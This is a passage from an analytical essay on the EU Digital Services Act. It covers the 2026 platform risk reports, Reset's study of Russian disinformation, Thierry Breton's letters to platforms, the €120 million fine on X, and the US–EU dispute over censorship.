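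Scott and Jahangir (2026) gave a first account of the third round in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December 2026, when the round was still incomplete. The clearest change concerns children. Most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat, for example, added the risks that children under 13 get onto the service and that criminals recruit minors there.

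Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, which audits Pornhub too, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The guidelines make such a finding easier to justify because the platform did not write them. But FTI also failed X in an audit without comparable guidance, so the choice of auditor may matter as much as the benchmark.

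Companies also wrote much more about generative AI. X acknowledged that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but discussed it mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere. The Commission, however, is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on TikTok. The number has the same weakness as Meta's proactive rate in 2021, because it counts only what the company caught.

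The basic data are not settled either. Since July 2025, a standard format has applied to the moderation reports that platforms publish alongside their entries in the Commission's Transparency Database. According to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it met platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss data quality, the labels for different kinds of violation, and inconsistencies in how companies apply the two systems. The Commission was still working on how to make platforms' figures accurate and comparable four and a half years after Douek's episode on whether outsiders can trust them.

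Regulators also depend on these documents for their own overview. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published its first report on recurrent systemic risks on 18 November 2025. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators had spent the previous year reviewing the companies' assessments and audits. The main risks, as summarized in the law firm ECIJA's *Report Article 35.2 DSA* (2025), are close to the categories already listed in Article 34. The Board also reviewed measures against the risks, but it could hardly use measurements that the companies had not included in their reports.

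More detailed standards would help with much of this, and they are on the way. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the EU's code of conduct on disinformation enters the scope of the audits in the 2025–2026 cycle, following the code on hate speech. But detailed standards also carry a risk that Daphne Keller raised in 2022, when she argued that compliance systems could standardise how platforms govern speech. A company that knows what its auditor will look for has a reason to adopt the measures that are easiest to document, whether or not they suit its users. Audits that check paperwork without testing results already bear out Ari Waldman's warning in Jotwell about performance. Keller's warning is harder to test from the reports, because that would require comparing what people can post on different platforms before and after the audits began.

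## 2023 to 2026: Enforcement, free speech and the conflict with the United States

Weeks before the Act began to bind the largest platforms, two politicians raised the possibility of shutting some of them down. Riots had spread across France after a police officer shot dead a teenager on 27 June 2023. Speaking to mayors about social media, President Emmanuel Macron said the state might need to "regulate or cut them off" when things got out of hand. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner who oversaw the Act, then said that platforms would have to delete calls for revolt immediately, according to DFRLab's *The most profound social media ban that never happened* (2023). The show notes of *Moderated Content* called the threats "frankly frightening", though this was the programme's description and not Douek's alone.

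The Act gives officials far less power than that. Under Article 51, a national regulator can ask a court to restrict access to a service, normally for four weeks, but only after its other powers have failed. The breach must also cause serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Merely carrying videos of a riot would not meet those conditions.

### The study of Russian disinformation

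On 30 August 2023, days after the first platforms' duties under the Act began, the Commission published a study of Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine. Reset, a research group that had tracked the propaganda since the invasion, wrote the study to show how regulators could apply Articles 34 and 35. It had to decide when harmful content becomes a systemic risk, which the Act does not define.

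The study, published by the European Union, uses a two-step method. A researcher first judges the content's severity using a modified version of the Rabat Plan of Action, United Nations guidance from 2012 on when states may restrict incitement to hatred. This involves considering the context, the speaker's status and intent, the content and form of the statement, the audience, and the likelihood of harm. The researcher then measures reach by counting followers, views, likes, comments and shares. The more severe the content, the smaller the audience it needs to count as systemic. A call to murder Ukrainians might qualify with a few thousand viewers, while a misleading claim about gas supplies would need many more. Reset set no numerical threshold and conceded that the first step "cannot achieve an absolute measurement of risk or harm".

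Reset applied this method to nearly seven million posts published from December 2021 to December 2022 by more than 2,200 hand-picked accounts on six platforms. Some accounts openly represented a Russian state body, and others belonged to people who worked or had worked for one. A third group had no known link to the Russian state but posted material "often similar or identical" to what the official accounts posted. Reset divided the accounts into "Kremlin-backed" and "Kremlin-aligned". Because of the speakers' identities and the war, it treated "anything published by these actor accounts as potentially causing systemic risk".

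The roughly 1,110 Kremlin-backed accounts received at least 19 billion views, and the Kremlin-aligned accounts at least 80 billion. Reset concluded that both groups posed a systemic risk and that the platforms had not done enough to reduce it.

Douek and Stamos discussed the study a week later, in the episode transcribed in Stanford Law School's *MC "Weekly" Update 9/6*. Stamos said that an academic journal would have rejected the study for its poor documentation and that it vindicated critics who call the Act censorship. Douek said she completely agreed and added further objections. The study seemed to her to measure risk by engagement with an "extremely broad" and opaquely chosen set of accounts. The set went well beyond RT and other state media, and she was not sure that human rights law would allow a ban on everything published by even those outlets.

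The view counts support her point about breadth, because about four-fifths of the views Reset counted belong to the group with the loosest definition. A Slovak blogger who sincerely believes that sanctions hurt Slovakia more than Russia and often links to the Russian embassy could have been listed by Reset as Kremlin-aligned. If the blog's readership then doubled, the measured risk would rise, even if every post was lawful and contained no false statements.

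Parts of the study are more precise. Reset checked the most popular posts about the Bucha massacre from the listed accounts and found disinformation in 85% of those on Facebook and all of those on TikTok. It also uncovered a network of at least 30 Facebook accounts, with 1.6 million followers, that posed as local news outlets while spreading Russian state media. This network fits Douek's account of the 2016 Russian campaign, in which the problem was hidden coordination rather than what the posts said. But Reset's reach totals combine such networks with people who openly repeat Russian arguments.

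Douek overstated one objection. She said Reset's study contained no important discussion of free expression or of false positives (posts that platforms remove by mistake). Reset did warn that mitigation can go too far, and it recommended measuring false positives. It also described how false complaints had shut down the accounts of independent media in Ukraine and elsewhere. But its main findings concern harmful posts that stayed up and audiences that grew, and they include no estimate of how much lawful speech platforms would remove if they followed its advice.

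She also complained, more broadly, that dry, technical language made a controversial political position look like a simple reading of the law. Breton had just promised that Europe would have no ministry of truth, and the Act's defenders described it as a law about process and transparency. Douek thought the study "gives lie to" that description because in it Reset told platforms to suppress much more Russian disinformation, however the Commission chose to define it. Reset did say that companies need not have banned or demoted every Kremlin-aligned account, but it classed all these accounts as a severe systemic risk, which platforms have a duty to mitigate.

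How much this matters depends on the study's status, which Douek and Stamos did not know. Stamos said he would not have objected if an activist group had written it, but that it was inappropriate coming from a government. An outside group wrote it under contract. According to its legal notice, it reflects only its authors' views, and the European Commission's *Digital Services Act study* (2023) describes it as independent and one of many sources that officials can use when reviewing risk assessments. The study was therefore not official policy, but the officials who enforce the Act had commissioned it and could rely on it. Tech Policy Press' *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk* adds that the Commission, unlike the national regulators, is not an independent body, so politics may affect its judgements about public debate.

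In the same episode, Douek welcomed some of what the Act had already produced. Meta had promised to tell EU users when it demoted their posts and to let them appeal, which she called "a really good thing", since demotion can do as much damage as removal. She had viewed individual appeals less favorably in 2022. She was less impressed by the new chronological feeds, which she considered a performative response to anxiety about algorithms. Recent research suggested the feeds would not have the effects lawmakers expected.

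### Speech law in Europe and the United States

European and American law treat the same propaganda differently. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression but permits limits that have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. In March 2022 the EU banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and that July its General Court rejected RT France's challenge to the ban.

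The First Amendment leaves much less room for such a ban. American governments can punish speech in a few narrow categories, such as true threats and incitement to imminent lawbreaking. Courts rarely uphold other restrictions based on what a person says. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it.

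Officials can also pressure the company that carries the speech instead of passing a ban. Americans call this "jawboning", and Douek has discussed it at length on her podcast with the law professor Genevieve Lakier. They recorded Stanford Law School's *Government Platform Communication, Jawboning, and the First Amendment* in July 2023, after a district court barred much of the federal government from contacting platforms about moderation. Douek called jawboning "a concern to take seriously" and said the question was what form the concern should take.

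The Supreme Court partly answered that question in 2024. In *NRA v. Vullo*, it held unanimously that officials may not use threats of enforcement to make private companies punish speech the officials dislike. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, it rejected a challenge to the federal government's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs had not shown that those contacts caused the restrictions they complained of. American officials may therefore criticise a platform but not threaten it, and a user whose post is removed may be unable to prove whether officials criticised the platform or threatened it.

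Under the Act's risk duties, a European regulator can tell a platform to reduce the risk from lawful posts or face a fine. The same demand from an American regulator would probably be unconstitutional. For protection, Europeans rely on the rule that the measures must be proportionate, which a court can enforce once the Commission has taken a formal decision. But a commissioner's threatening letter is not a formal decision, so a court cannot annul it.

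### Breton's letters

Breton wrote several such letters. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, he published warnings to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube about illegal content and disinformation, and gave X 24 hours to respond. On 16 October, Douek and Stamos interviewed Brian Fishman, who had led Facebook's policy on terrorism. The episode's description, in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Moderated Content*, mentions bad incentives created by "misguided political pressure (looking at you, EU)". The wording can't be attributed to any one speaker. A company with a day to prove that it is acting can point to the number of posts it has removed, before anyone knows how many of them it should have left up.

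Breton sent his most damaging letter on 12 August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. He reminded Musk of X's duty to limit the amplification of harmful content, citing recent unrest in the United Kingdom and the coming interview. He also wrote that X had to protect freedom of expression. Soave (2024) quoted that passage in the American magazine *Reason* and argued that the threat of sanctions cancelled out the assurance.

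On the next day's podcast, transcribed in Stanford Law School's *News Update 8/13*, Douek called the letter a political stunt, "a moment of absolute insanity," and both "stupid" and "really dangerous." She considered whether it was jawboning but thought it highly unlikely to change the interview. Stamos argued mainly that a European official had no business policing an American election. Douek was more worried about the Act itself, which she said "could have been this really serious attempt" to deal with both the unaccountable power of platforms and the danger of government interference. She argued that Breton had helped people who say that any regulation of platforms will lead to abuse, and that if they won, the companies would stay as opaque as before.

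The Commission told reporters that it had no advance notice of the letter and that its president had not approved it. Breton resigned a month later. The Commission did not act on the threat, which suggests that its formal procedure restrained Breton. But the Act had allowed its chief enforcer to pressure a platform over political speech without starting that procedure, and X could not challenge the letter in court.

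### The fine on X

The investigation of X that the Commission had opened in December 2023 covered illegal content and manipulation as well as transparency, and the Commission finished the transparency part first. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, for three breaches:

| Breach | Fine | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmark (Article 25) | €45 million | Anyone could buy "verified" status without a meaningful check of who they were, which deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation |
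| Advertising repository (Article 39) | €35 million | Delays and poor design made it hard to use, and it left out an ad's content, topic and payer |
| Researchers' access to public data (Article 40) | €40 million | X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, and its application process put needless obstacles in their way |

None of these breaches concerns what people may say on X. The Act does not require platforms to verify their users, so X could have kept selling the badge if the badge had not falsely implied that X had verified the buyer. The Commission also did not find that X had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk under Article 34 or 35.

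In October 2025 the Commission announced similar preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, saying that both had denied researchers adequate access to public data. According to the American Society of International Law, the Commission also found that Facebook and Instagram made users go through too many steps to report illegal content.

When Stamos listed the good parts of the Act in August 2024, he started with child safety and Douek added "Transparency". Two of the three breaches concern the Act's main disclosure rules, but she made the remark sixteen months before the fine, so it is not evidence of what she thought of the decision or the amount.

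### The American charge of censorship

The US government condemned the fine anyway. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on American platforms and the American people. The day before, Vice President JD Vance had said the EU was punishing X for refusing to censor. Bernard notes that US officials had long attacked the Act as a tool of censorship, while platforms loosened their rules on hate speech and misinformation in line with the Trump administration's demands.

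Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed companies including X, Meta and Reddit. The committee's Republicans then argued in a detailed report that the Act forces companies to change their moderation rules worldwide, and so censors Americans (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026) used nonpublic documents to argue that the Commission had pressed platforms for ten years to moderate political speech, starting with forums it set up in 2015 and 2016.

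The Commission replies that the Act applies only to services in the EU, that other laws define what is illegal, and that the fine on X had nothing to do with censorship. The Commission is right about the fine. The argument about worldwide rules is harder to settle. Companies can limit a restriction to Europe, and Reset's study shows that Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Twitter and Telegram did this when the EU banned Russian state media. But YouTube went further and banned those outlets worldwide. A single set of rules is cheaper to run, so a company may well choose to apply a European requirement to Americans even though the Act does not oblige it to.

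Breton's letter to Musk is stronger evidence against the Act than the committee's ten-year history, because the Act did not apply to any platform for most of those ten years. In the letter, Breton invoked the Act by name over lawful political speech by an American in the United States, which is close to what the committee says the law is for.

On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of leading efforts to make American platforms censor Americans. They were Breton, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. The Commission condemned the decision. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The measure itself raises a free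 speech problem, because everyone on the list except Breton had never held power over a platform under the Act and had instead published research, criticised companies or helped people targeted by online abuse.

In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. It accused the Commission of a superficial investigation, serious procedural errors and a strained reading of the Act. The case should lead to a first judicial interpretation of the rules on deceptive design, ads and research data. It is unlikely to clarify what counts as a systemic risk, because the fine does not depend on that.

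### Cases about systemic risk

The Commission has also applied the risk articles to TikTok, AliExpress and Temu. In August 2024, a week before Breton wrote to Musk, it bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw a programme that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos. TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks. In June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress and preliminarily found that the company had failed to properly assess or reduce the risk of illegal goods. It made the same preliminary finding about Temu in July. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender system were addictive, and that its screen-time tools did too little to help.

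All of these cases concern product design or illegal goods, where a regulator can order a change without deciding which political opinions people should see. The Grok investigation, open since January 2026, is partly of this kind because it concerns sexualised images of real people.

The investigation of Meta comes closer to the judgement about speech that Douek warned of in 2022. The Commission opened it on 30 April 2024. Douek and Stamos released a podcast episode that week, and its notes describe the investigation without the alarm of the previous summer. The Commission was investigating Meta's plan to close CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track what was spreading on Facebook, without an adequate replacement before the European elections. It also suspected that Meta was doing too little against foreign influence campaigns and deceptive ads, and it questioned Meta's policy of recommending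 less political content. To decide both of these last points, the Commission would have to say which political posts Meta should show to fewer people and which it was wrong to hold back.
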